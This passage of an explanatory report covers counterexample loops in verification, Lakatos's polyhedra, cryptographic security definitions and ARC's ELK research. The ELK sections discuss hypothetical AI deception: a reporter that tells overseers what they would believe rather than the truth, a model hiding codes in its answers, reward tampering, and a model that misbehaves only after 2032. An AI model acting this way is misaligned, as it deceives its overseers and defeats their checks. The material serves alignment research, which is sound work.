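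The three parts have advanced at different speeds. AI systems have become very good at producing proofs, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis demonstrates. But a safety guarantee also needs a correct statement to prove. Mathematicians had already agreed on how to state the Riemann hypothesis, while there is no such agreed statement of "this system will not cause serious harm". Dai and colleagues' results suggest how difficult it is to write one. For 87% of the competition problems, none of the small models' drafts was correct, although each problem came with a careful description and examples.

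#### Can anyone define harm?

Critics object that harm is hard to specify formally. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to schedule patients, and the system must follow the specification that no admitted patient may wait more than four hours. The system could satisfy it by admitting fewer people. If we add that it must never make any patient worse off, we may forbid it from treating the most urgent case first. The first version is too weak and the second is too strong, and it isn't clear that everyone would accept any version between them.

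When harm is hard to define exactly, engineers can write a safety specification that is deliberately too strict, forbidding some harmless actions in order to exclude all the harmful ones. For a power grid controller, they could require the voltage and frequency to stay within fixed limits, even though brief deviations usually do no damage. This sacrifices some performance. The approach works when limiting a few measurable quantities is enough to prevent every dangerous outcome. It works less well for a system that gives advice, because the harm depends on what people then do, and a rule strict enough to exclude every harmful result might forbid the system from saying anything useful.

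The world model raises a similar difficulty. According to *Sciduction*, engineers can need several months to model the timing of even a relatively simple microcontroller by hand, and a city or an economy is far more complicated. If the model leaves out something important, the proof doesn't cover it, just as the loop never queried the input 7.

Computers can learn part of the model from measurements. *Sciduction* describes GameTime, a tool that learns how long a program takes to run on a particular processor. For a test program with 256 possible paths, GameTime measured nine and accurately predicted the running times of all 256. Its guarantee is probabilistic and holds only if the processor's behavior has the general form that the tool assumes. This is encouraging for machines with stable, measurable behavior, but there is no comparable reason to think that a few measurements would be enough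 to model human behavior.

The approach therefore looks most promising for systems with a narrow task and a limited set of actions. For anything broader, people would have to write a first specification, look for harmful plans it allows, and revise it each time they find one. The specification itself would then be a candidate in a counterexample loop.

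## When counterexamples change the definition: mathematics and cryptography

In every loop so far, somebody either wrote the specification in advance or could give the right answer for a particular case. Mathematicians studying solid shapes and cryptographers studying secrecy started with only a goal stated in ordinary words, and the counterexamples they found changed what those words meant.

### A formula, a proof and some awkward solids

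A polyhedron is a solid with flat faces, such as a cube or a pyramid. In 1750, Leonhard Euler noticed a pattern in the number of corners (V), edges (E) and faces (F): V − E + F = 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The philosopher Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, tells the story of this formula as an argument in an imaginary classroom, with the real history in the footnotes. The teacher presents a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811:

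1. Imagine that the surface is made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. F has dropped by one, so V − E + F should now be 1. For the cube, 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. The cube needs five diagonals, and 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either a face and an edge, or a face, two edges and a corner, so the total still doesn't change. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

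A pupil objects to step 3 because removing a triangle from the middle removes only a face. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample because it refutes a step of the proof, although the cube still satisfies the formula. The teacher repairs the step by removing triangles only from the outside and, after another objection, only in a suitable order. A spurious counterexample in CEGAR is similar, since it exposes a fault in the model and not in the system.

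A global counterexample breaks the formula itself. The table shows four of them. The totals come from Lakatos's dialogue.

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F | Step of the proof that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Two tetrahedra that share one edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Large cube with a small cube on top | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 | 2 |

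The first solid has the corners, edges and faces of two cubes, so its total is 2 + 2 = 4. Simon Lhuilier described it in 1812–13, after seeing crystals enclosed in other crystals. The picture frame consists of four bars joined by mitres. Each joint has four corners and four edges, and each bar adds four edges and four faces, so the total is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

The result for the frame depends on the joints. If we cut the same shape out of a single board, the front and back are each one ring-shaped face instead of four faces. The count becomes 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, which satisfies the formula, but only by coincidence, because the hole lowers the total by 2 and the two ring-shaped faces each raise it by 1.

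### What to do with a counterexample

In CEGIS, a counterexample always means that the candidate is wrong. Here it could instead mean that the definition of "polyhedron" is wrong, and the pupils disagree about whether to change the formula or the definition. One pupil wants to abandon the formula, which would also discard its correct results for other polyhedra.

Another pupil changes the definition to exclude the awkward case, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. If a polyhedron is a surface rather than a solid, the cube with a cavity is two polyhedra, and each satisfies the formula. But two tetrahedra that share an edge form a single surface, so the pupil adds that exactly two faces must meet at every edge. Excluding the picture frame requires another clause, about how planes cut through the shape, and Lakatos notes that this clause also excludes some solids with no tunnel. He took several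 of these definitions from papers that Ernest de Jonquières published in 1890, 140 years after Euler's discovery. Redefining polyhedra this way eventually makes the formula uninformative. A third pupil sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as any system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2, which would make counterexamples impossible.

We could also keep the definition and reinterpret the case. In the dialogue *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, the pupils discuss a spiky solid with 12 star-shaped faces, for which 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. One pupil insists that its faces are really 60 triangles, which gives 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Each count is correct under a different interpretation of "face", and the pupil prefers the second only because it saves the formula.

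A more honest response is to restrict the theorem. We can list the exceptions and say that the formula holds for polyhedra without cavities or tunnels, but we can't know that the list is complete. Lhuilier's list, for example, left out the joined tetrahedra, which Friedrich Hessel described 20 years later. Or we can restrict the theorem to convex polyhedra, those without dents or holes. This excludes many solids that satisfy the formula, such as an L-shaped block (12 − 18 + 8 = 2), and doesn't explain why convexity should matter.

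The teacher's own method is to find the step of the proof that fails and turn it into a condition. The picture frame fails at step 1, because we can't stretch it flat after removing a face. The teacher calls a polyhedron "simple" if we can do this, and claims the formula only for simple polyhedra. This one condition excludes the first three solids in the table.

The fourth solid is simple, but its total is 3. The small cube sits in the middle of the large cube's top face, which leaves a ring-shaped face around it. In step 2, a line from the inner edge of the ring to the outer edge adds an edge but doesn't divide the face in two. The teacher therefore adds a second condition, that every such line must divide a face in two. A less careful pupil had expected the teacher to require that all faces be triangles, which would have excluded even the cube.

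The philosopher Gregory Currie puts this method in logical notation. The original conjecture is ∀*x*(P*x* → Q*x*), where P means "is a polyhedron" and Q means "satisfies the formula". The improved theorem is ∀*x*(P′*x* → Q*x*), where P′ combines the premises that the proof uses. Monster-barring also replaces P, but with a version based only on the counterexample. Because P′ comes from the proof, we can see what each condition is for.

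This method also has drawbacks. It requires a proof, which can be difficult to analyze. The new theorem may still be too narrow. For example, the frame cut from a single board satisfies the formula but neither of the conditions. It is also unclear when to stop adding conditions. One pupil wants to make every step a condition, and another replies that the proof has endless assumptions, including that triangles have three sides. They consider adding only the steps that a counterexample has refuted, but this leaves undiscovered exceptions in place. They also consider adding every step that isn't obviously true, but this depends on what seems obvious.

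The benefit was a better concept. *Simple* polyhedra are the ones we could inflate into a sphere, whereas the picture frame would inflate into a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations* (Bağçe and Başkent, 2009) traces how the counterexamples correspond to ideas in topology, the study of properties that survive stretching. For a closed surface in one piece whose faces have no holes, V − E + F is 2 minus twice the number of tunnels. The picture frame has one tunnel, so we should expect its total of 0. Mathematicians now use this number to tell surfaces apart.

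### How typical Euler's formula is

In another of Lakatos's examples, Cauchy had argued that if a sequence of continuous functions approaches a limit, the limit is continuous too. But the functions *x*, *x*², *x*³ and so on are all continuous for *x* from 0 to 1, and their limit is 0 everywhere except at *x* = 1, where it jumps to 1. According to *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (Corfield, 2009), Lakatos credits Philipp Seidel with discovering the method in the 1840s, when he found the missing condition in Cauchy's proof. The condition, now called uniform convergence, is that the functions approach the limit at a common rate for all *x*.

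Critics doubt that much of mathematics developed in this way. *What is Dialectical Philosophy of Mathematics?* argues that refutations are rare in general and almost absent from twentieth-century mathematics, and reports the common complaint that no other theorem developed quite like Euler's. Corfield finds the method too narrow to describe how mathematicians discuss new concepts, and says that Lakatos does not explain how concepts change once a theory has axioms. Larvor, in *Lakatos as historian of mathematics*, suggests that the shortage of examples may partly reflect how people usually write the history of mathematics, but he concludes that Lakatos's view does not fit the historical record.

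The dialogue is also a tidied version of events, as Lakatos says himself. Real mathematicians did not raise these objections in this order. Bloor, in *Polyhedra and the Abominations of Leviticus*, describes the book as partly advocacy and looks for social causes behind the different reactions to counterexamples.

These criticisms matter for a general theory of mathematical progress, but here we only need the process to have worked at least occasionally. We can't infer from the examples how often it fails, because historians are unlikely to write about a vague idea that never became a theorem.

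### From stories about attackers to a definition of secrecy

Cryptographers faced a similar problem with the word "secret". An obvious requirement is that an attacker who sees an encrypted message can't recover the original. Around 1980, a scheme for playing poker without physical cards showed that this requirement was too weak. Adi Shamir, Ronald Rivest and Leonard Adleman had proposed representing each card by a number, then encrypting it by raising the number to a secret power and keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime. Richard Lipton pointed out that the encrypted number leaks information about the card.

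The prime 11 shows how. If we divide the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on by 11, the only nonzero remainders are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9, which we'll call square numbers. If the secret power is 3, the card 3 becomes 27, which leaves a remainder of 5, and the card 2 becomes 8. Only 3 and 5 are square numbers, so each card stays in its original group, square or non-square. The same happens with every power the scheme allows. An opponent who can't read a card can therefore still tell which group it belongs to, which is enough to cheat.

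Using only square numbers for the cards would stop this leak, but some other property might leak instead, so the fix would be like monster-barring. In 1982, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a definition that covers every property at once. Encryption is *semantically secure* if whatever an attacker can efficiently work out about a message from its encrypted form, they could have worked out almost as well from the message's length alone.

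An equivalent definition is a game. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length, receives the encryption of one of them, chosen at random, and guesses which it was. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time. This definition makes P precise, and the question now has the same form as the problems at the start of this report: is there a scheme *x* such that, for every efficient attacker *y*, *y* does not do noticeably better than chance?

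The definition rules out some popular designs. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of the private key can decrypt it. If the same message always produces the same result, an attacker who expects either "yes" or "no" can encrypt both and compare the results with the intercepted message. Encryption must therefore involve randomness, and textbook RSA does not meet the definition because it uses none.

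The definition also made proofs possible. Goldwasser and Micali designed a scheme that encrypts one bit at a time, using a number N that is the product of two secret primes. It encrypts a 0 as a random square modulo N, and a 1 as a random non-square of a kind that nobody knows how to distinguish efficiently from a square without the primes. They proved that anyone who could win the game noticeably more than half the time could also distinguish these squares from these non-squares. If that problem is as hard as it seems, the scheme is secure in the game against every efficient attacker, including those using methods nobody has thought of. Failed attacks could not have justified this claim, however many there were, and nobody could have stated it without the definition.

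### Attacks that the definition left out

The attacker in Goldwasser and Micali's game only sees encrypted messages. In practice, an attacker can often also send altered messages to the recipient and observe the response. The Goldwasser–Micali scheme is vulnerable to this. Multiplying an encrypted bit by the non-square in the public key flips the bit it encrypts, so an attacker who can get the result decrypted learns the original. The security proof still holds, because the game doesn't allow the attacker to request decryptions.

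Cryptographers responded by strengthening the definition. By 1991, 15 years after public-key encryption was introduced, they had a version in which the attacker may request the decryption of any message except the one under attack. This version is now the usual standard. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that the threat was practical. Web servers that used a common form of RSA revealed whether a decrypted message had the right format, and an attacker could use about a million of these responses to decrypt a recorded message.

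Other attacks use information that the mathematical model leaves out. In 1996, Paul Kocher showed that the time a computer takes to decrypt messages can reveal the private key. The definition treats decryption as a function with an input and an output but no running time.

A 2002 security proof for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, covered several versions of its encryption but assumed that each encrypted packet arrives whole. In 2009, Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson sent packets a little at a time. The receiving computer decrypted the start of each packet to find its length, then waited for that many bytes before checking for tampering. By counting how many bytes it accepted, they could recover 32 bits of a secret message with a probability of about one in 260,000 per attempt. Researchers then wrote new security definitions that account for packets arriving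 in pieces.

### The dispute over "provable security"

In 2004, the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes criticized this style of research in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*. They argued that the name is too strong, since the theorems depend on unproved assumptions and on a model of what the attacker can do. The proofs can also be wrong. In 1994, Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, a way of preparing messages for RSA, and their security proof became an important argument for adopting it. Seven years later, Victor Shoup found that the proof did not establish as strong a form of security as people had thought. Other cryptographers soon gave a different proof that works for RSA.

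Koblitz and Menezes also pointed out that a correct proof may guarantee very little at the key sizes people use. Suppose a proof shows how to turn any attack into a method for factoring a large number, but the method takes 2⁴⁰ times as long as the attack. If factoring takes 2⁸⁰ steps, the proof rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2⁴⁰ steps, and an ordinary computer can perform that many.

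Oded Goldreich, a leading cryptography theorist, replied in 2006 that Koblitz and Menezes's article rested on philosophical flaws and misconceptions about the field. Both sides have a point. Koblitz and Menezes are right that a user who hears "provably secure" may expect more than the theorem states, but their examples don't support a return to informal arguments. Shoup could identify the error in OAEP's proof because the claim was precise enough to check, and the SSH attack showed exactly which assumption to change.

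### Cryptography as a precedent for alignment

In *My research methodology*, Christiano uses this history to defend his practice of telling stories about how an alignment proposal could fail. He says that early researchers in modern cryptography similarly told stories about how someone might learn a secret, and that definitions such as semantic security emerged only gradually. Researchers who studied interactive proofs, in which one party convinces another through a series of questions and answers, also relied on intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning" before they could define them.

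He acknowledges that most of theoretical computer science moves quickly past this stage, which he attributes partly to researchers' growing reluctance to work on problems that are hard to formalize. He notes that few people have tried his approach to alignment. He also accepts that the comparison is imperfect, because a theorist can specify a difficult graph completely by listing every point and connection, whereas a story about the world always leaves something out.

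Wei Dai, who wrote a widely used cryptography library, commented that the analogy had made him much more pessimistic and asked why it hadn't done the same for Christiano. Christiano replied that he wasn't sure, and that he might become more pessimistic if he studied cases where analyses had been wrong in subtle, surprising ways. But in his experience, theorists can usually describe possible attacks that a security proof doesn't cover, and real systems stay vulnerable mainly because people give security a low priority. He expected that even a non-specialist with a theoretical background, such as himself, could find such gaps in almost any system with a supposed proof.

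Christiano proposed SSH as a test and asked Wei Dai which of four situations it was in: the proof has no important weakness, people already know of one, an interested non-specialist could find one with moderate effort, or an expert could find one with significant effort. Christiano guessed the second, or failing that the third. The 2009 attack gives his guess some support, because anyone who read the earlier proof could have seen that it assumed whole packets. Still, seven years passed before anyone published an attack that exploited this assumption, which suggests that people can list a model's assumptions without knowing which ones will matter.

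Christiano also doubted that the two fields are alike. Cryptographers must defend against attackers who already exist, while alignment researchers mainly try to avoid creating an adversary. That could make their task easier, but it doesn't help them define success. Cryptographers could refine their definitions partly because Bleichenbacher, Kocher and others demonstrated their attacks, and a recovered message left little doubt that an attack worked. A story about how a future AI system might deceive its developers doesn't provide such evidence, and by the time a real case did, the damage might be irreversible.

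## Running the loop on a written alignment proposal

Alignment researchers can rarely demonstrate the failures that worry them most, so they argue about written descriptions instead. Christiano's nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives a detailed account of how it does this in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The paper applies the game of builder and breaker to the problem of getting an AI system to report something that it has worked out but that people can't see for themselves.

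### The diamond in the SmartVault

Their example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond. The machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system runs it. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate some of the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the actions that lead to the best-rated video.

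But people can rate only what the camera shows. If the actions swap the diamond for a convincing fake, the video will look perfect. More cameras would help only until the system found a plan that looked good on all of them.

If a predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a fake, its calculations must account for the swap somewhere. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a *reporter*, an extra component that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

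### The five moves of a round

1. The builder proposes a strategy for training the reporter.
2. The breaker describes a test case, which is a way the predictor and the people might reason that could make the strategy fail.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the training should produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's case is implausible, by asking for more details and looking for contradictions.

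If the builder's objection succeeds, the breaker returns to move 2 and looks for another test case. If the objection fails, the builder returns to move 1 with a new strategy.

A counterexample has to meet three conditions. The model must understand the question. Its answer must be clearly wrong, not just debatable, such as "the diamond is in the room" after someone has carried it away. The model must also have the information needed to give the right answer, as when it correctly predicts the visible effects of a theft but answers that no theft happened.

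The test case can be unlikely, as long as it involves no logical contradictions or physical impossibilities. Christiano and colleagues accept unlikely cases because they fear that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to replace it. They also expect to study the worst case faster, since they can use very simple examples instead of waiting for experiments.

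Neither player has to be precise at the start. The builder usually begins with a broad idea, such as "use only the labels that people are sure of", and the breaker tries to defeat every version of it at once. If that is hard, the builder adds details so the breaker has a more specific target. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal but could formalize it if necessary. When they try to make a vague counterexample precise and can't, they take it as a sign that they relied too much on intuition.

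### Three rounds on the SmartVault

The builder proposes to **train the reporter on easy questions**. A weak AI operates the vault at first, so that people can always tell from the video what happened. People label these cases, and the builder hopes that a reporter trained on them will also answer hard questions honestly.

In the breaker's test case, the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. Their networks use different variables. A person might have a variable for the diamond's location, while the predictor has one for what is at each point in space. The builder wants a *direct translator*, which searches the predictor's points for the diamond and reports where it is. The breaker describes a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that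 belief.

Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still in the room?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | No | Yes | No |

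The last row is a distinguishing input. In the loop that Jha, Gulwani and colleagues designed, the user's answer would decide between the candidates. Here, a person who watched the video would answer "yes", which would favor the wrong reporter.

Christiano and colleagues claim only that nothing in the data prevents training from producing the human simulator. If people sometimes label cases wrongly, the data will favor the simulator, because it copies their mistakes.

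**A human operator supplies the labels.** The builder now asks one person to operate the vault and try to fool the observers. The operator knows what happened, so the labels can be right even when the observers are wrong.

Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, checks for those, and sees nothing wrong. Observers who checked three weaknesses at random would miss the attack 97% of the time, so a reporter that simulated them would often contradict the operator's labels.

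The breaker responds with a better simulator, which looks for signs of all 100 weaknesses. It catches every trick a human operator could devise, unless the trick also fools the predictor, in which case the direct translator gets it wrong too. The labels therefore can't distinguish the two reporters. The reporters would differ only if the AI used an attack no person could have thought of, such as one based on an effect in transistors that people don't understand.

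**Add AI help.** The builder then proposes AI assistants that run experiments, find arguments and explain what they learn, so that the operator can understand such attacks too. The breaker grants that developers can train such assistants to be honest, despite many doubts about whether they can.

The breaker objects that gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments, may acquire some kinds of knowledge with much less computation than science requires. For example, training a model to explain why a protein folds as it does may take far more computation than training one only to predict its shape. ARC wants a competitive strategy, one that needs only slightly more computation than training the AI without it. Within that limit, the assistants may be unable to teach people everything the predictor has learned. A reporter that simulates the best-informed person possible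 within the limit would fit all the labels but still miss attacks that rely on the rest of the predictor's knowledge.

All three counterexamples use the same bad reporter, which simulates a better-informed person each time. This resembles the search for the constant 334,455, where each counterexample ruled out little more than the one before. In a fourth round, the builder searches directly for the model of the world that would best help people predict the videos, and the breaker points out that this model may contain nothing that people recognize as a diamond. Christiano and colleagues then conclude that better data won't be enough.

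The builder's later strategies instead try to make training prefer the direct translator when both reporters fit the data. One is to penalize complicated reporters, but if the predictor is complicated enough, translating its calculations could be harder than simulating a person.

### How the game differs from CEGIS and CEGAR

| In the formal loops | In the game | Where the match breaks down |
|---|---|---|
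| A candidate program | A strategy for training the reporter | The builder may leave many details open |
| A fixed candidate space | Any strategy the builder can think of | Nobody can search all of it |
| A written specification | No clearly wrong answers from a model that has the information, at little extra cost | People must judge what a model "knows" |
| The checker | The breaker | Failing to find a counterexample proves nothing |
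| A counterexample | A test case and a bad reporter | It is an argument, which nobody can run |
| CEGAR's replay test | The builder's plausibility challenge | There is no real system to replay it on |
| The counterexample store | Failure stories that the players remember | People must judge whether each story applies to a new strategy |
| Proof that no candidate works | A case that defeats every strategy | It covers only the strategies that people have tried |

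The plausibility challenge can expose a false counterexample. *My research methodology* includes a story in which an AI predicts everything, including the data on its own computer, by simulating the world at the level of atoms. Christiano noticed that this was impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But he then found that a more modest version, in which the AI merely uses concepts lower-level than ours or alien to us, caused the same problem.

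The builder's challenge can refute a failure story but cannot confirm one, as CEGAR's replay can, so a story that survives the challenge may still be false. Rohin Shah asked Christiano when a failure story is convincing enough to make him look for a new algorithm. Christiano replied that he considers a story plausible until proven implausible, "so I have a pretty low bar". The low bar makes him less likely to accept a dangerous strategy but more likely to reject a good one.

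The open-ended candidate space also rules out the usual argument for termination, which needs a finite list of candidates. The builder can always add a detail or combine two ideas, and Christiano told Shah that there are no clean lines between a big change to an algorithm and a new algorithm. It isn't clear how to count the candidates that a counterexample has eliminated.

### When to stop

Christiano and colleagues hope to end with either a strategy that nobody can break despite trying hard, which would then be ready for experiments, or a test case that defeats every strategy they can think of and makes them doubt that the problem has a solution.

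Both endings depend on what the researchers can think of. In Jha and Seshia's terms, the breaker answers counterexample queries but not correctness queries. In *My research methodology*, Christiano estimates a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy that reaches the first ending, but he doesn't expect "to literally have a proof-of-safety". The best he expects is convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure story.

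How much those years would prove depends on how well the breakers find flaws. The same few people often play both roles, so a builder may overlook a flaw for the same reason the breaker does. Repeated attempts add to the risk, because each flawed strategy gives the breaker another chance to miss something, as with the checker that accepted 2% of wrong programs.

Before deploying a strategy that had survived the game, Christiano would want proofs of whatever properties researchers can prove, and tests on inputs designed to cause failures. He would also change the training in ways that seem as harmful as possible without violating the assumptions of the safety argument, then check whether the system still behaved well. Researchers could also ask why they can't find a failure story and try to write an argument that none exists. He expects researchers to shift from theory to experiments before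 the work gets that far.

### Playing with probabilities

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski treats the game as cooperative. Both players want a safe plan, but the builder tries not to overlook a plan that works, while the breaker tries not to accept one that fails.

In Demski's version, the builder argues that the proposal is safe, using as few assumptions as possible, all stated and plausible. The breaker can attack an assumption or describe a case in which every assumption holds but the outcome is still bad. The second kind of counterexample exposes a gap in the reasoning, like the local counterexamples to Cauchy's proof about polyhedra.

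A counterexample no longer has to rule out a proposal if it is improbable. Suppose the builder assumes that at least one of several coins will land heads, and the breaker objects that they might all land tails. With ten coins, the chance of that is about one in a thousand, which may be too high if the result would be catastrophic. With a billion coins, the chance is small enough to ignore. The breaker may also point out that one unlikely counterexample suggests many similar ones, which together are too likely to dismiss.

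Demski also suggests counting how many assumptions can fail before a plan loses its last safety argument. Suppose there are three assumptions and three arguments, each based on a different pair. If any one assumption fails, one argument remains. If each assumption is 90% likely to hold, independently of the others, each argument has an 81% chance of holding, and there is a 97% chance that at least one does. Demski warns that people can inflate this count by including weak arguments.

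The game should become more formal as it goes on. If the breaker can find only a minor technical objection, the plan has probably survived the broader ones and is ready for more detail. Researchers need better definitions of words that keep causing trouble, such as "agent" or "optimization". Lakatos's pupils improved their idea of a polyhedron in a similar way.

#### The objection that speculative failures count for too much

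Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, objected in a comment that the game encourages people to keep assuming speculative dangers until they are searching only a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space".

Turner's example is a network that has learned from ordinary data and then receives a reward for approaching a diamond. A breaker might say the network could learn to pursue the reward itself and interfere with the process that provides it. Turner thinks the network will probably have a concept of a diamond before it has a detailed model of its own training, so the early rewards may train it to pursue diamonds. He admits that this could be wrong. But he often sees people conclude that simple reward training can't work, when they could investigate which training settings would make it fail.

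Demski replied that the builder can make this argument in the game. If the breaker finds an assumption that researchers can test, the builder can respond by testing it. He suggested that Turner may have identified a bad habit among players, who treat a counterexample as final and forget to return to ideas they have rejected. Turner agreed that he had been criticizing the game as he remembered people playing it, not the ideal version.

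They still disagreed about how much experiments can show. Demski doubts that observations of current systems will apply to much more capable ones, and thinks a large enough network may already contain a part that models its training. Turner expects training to favor simpler patterns at first. He also pointed out that the breaker's argument would count against any way of scoring a model's outputs, even a perfect one. Shah had raised a similar worry about Christiano's method.

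Turner's concern has a formal counterpart in CEGIS, where one false counterexample in the store can make the loop reject every correct program. Worst-case players knowingly accept this risk, but they can reduce the damage by recording the assumption behind each rejection. If they write "this fails if the network models its training early on" instead of just "this fails", an experiment could later test that assumption.

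### A contest with a written list of counterexamples

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to play as builders. *Prizes for ELK proposals* set the rules and listed the store of counterexamples in writing. An entry had to handle every counterexample on the list, so that the breaker would need a new one. ARC also gave prizes to four people for earlier proposals, including $5,000 to David Dalrymple, and added the counterexamples that broke those proposals to the list.

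The list is stricter than a CEGIS store, where each counterexample is a separate input. Each entry in the list describes a feature of the same imaginary world, such as "the human's model is much simpler than the predictor's", and a strategy had to work when all the features were present at once. The only alternative was to argue that some of the features were impossible or contradicted each other.

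The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. It then grouped the proposals by the counterexamples that broke them. These are some of the main groups:

| Idea | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that depend on what is really happening, not just on the video | A reporter that picks at random from the situations that fit the video |
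| Penalize reporters that would help someone predict what people believe | A human simulator with workings so scrambled that nobody can reuse them |
| Reward answers that are useful to another AI | A reporter that hides a code in its answers to questions people can't check |
| Penalize answers that change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes a little | A predictor in which small internal changes can represent big changes in the world |
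| Penalize reporters that use many of the predictor's internal values | A case where it takes fewer values to work out what people will believe than to find the truth |

The fourth idea, a penalty for sudden changes in the answer, came from a thought experiment. A thief puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, taking 1 second on the first attempt and half as long on each attempt after that. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical, and the direct translator describes them in almost the same way, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty should therefore favor the direct translator.

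The breaker replies that the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" to one of them is a small change to the predictor, but the sentence can then describe a completely different world. The direct translator has to change its answer suddenly, and the penalty counts against it for doing so.

Even with a written list, the judges had to decide whether an old counterexample applied to a new proposal. Some entries failed for a reason with an "identical structure" to a listed counterexample, but not technically the same one, and it was unclear whether they deserved a prize. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and using slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. A CEGIS system avoids this problem because it can run the new program on the stored input.

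Nobody won the advertised top prize of $50,000. The judges found some new ideas and counterexamples, but most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered. This suggests that ARC hadn't overlooked many obvious strategies, although the entrants all started from the same report and may have followed its reasoning.

### From failure stories to mathematical conjectures

Since the contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has moved toward questions with more precise answers. It published a paper on "formalizing the presumption of independence", a problem it considered central to its approach to ELK. The presumption is that two quantities are unrelated unless there is reason to think otherwise. ARC wants to use this kind of reasoning to predict a neural network's behavior from its internal structure, instead of testing it on samples.

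*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account of the Alignment Research Center's agenda, illustrates the difference with an example. Suppose we want to know what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. We check 1,000 of them and find that 520 do. Sampling would give an estimate of 52%, on the assumption that the other numbers resemble the ones we checked. A "mechanistic" estimate starts from the presumption that the numbers split evenly and that checking one gives no information about the others, so it stays at almost exactly 50% after the 1,000 results. Here, the mechanistic estimate is much closer to the truth.

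The same distinction matters for an AI system that behaves well in every test. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No number of tests before then would reveal the problem. Analyzing the model's internal structure might reveal it, even without an example of the bad behavior.

The central conjecture of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the matching sampling principle, is that for every type of network there is a mechanistic method that estimates its behavior at least as well as sampling does. The principle is meant to hold on average over networks whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are random. For one simple type, the multilayer perceptron, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling. ARC has launched a public contest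 to improve its methods for these networks. Anyone can test an entry by comparing its estimates with the network's actual outputs, so the judges need far less discretion than they did for ELK.

Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that random ones lack. In Hilton's earlier experiments on small language models, the best methods that ignored the model's internal structure did better than those that used it, though the methods that used it still beat simple sampling. ARC plans to watch for structure as it forms during training and use it to improve the estimates. It would then estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure and train the model to reduce that chance.

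If someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can understand how it works, inspecting a finished network may reveal nothing. This problem defeated some of the contest entries. It is also one reason to watch the network's structure form during training, which might avoid the problem.

Several parts of the plan still lack definitions. According to the *Mike's-Eye View*, ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic" and doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of describing a network's structure. ARC hopes to detect when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reason, but nobody has stated this hope as a precise conjecture. The plan also needs a mathematical function that scores outcomes as good or bad, which the author considers the most neglected part of the plan. So ARC has made more progress on the checker than on the specification.

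Christiano announced in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that he was back as executive director. He thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he sees ARC's research as a backup in case that happens. The research depends on two assumptions. He thinks the first, that every regular pattern in a computation has an explanation, is very likely true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the pattern. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

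Unlike in the original game, ARC could learn fairly soon if this research is on the wrong track. Christiano calls the research a "specific and falsifiable technical bet" and says that if it is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

### Language models as breakers

A language model could play the breaker and keep inventing failure stories indefinitely, but someone would still have to judge whether the stories were valid. Researchers have tested both skills on other kinds of writing, such as definitions, philosophical arguments and research plans.

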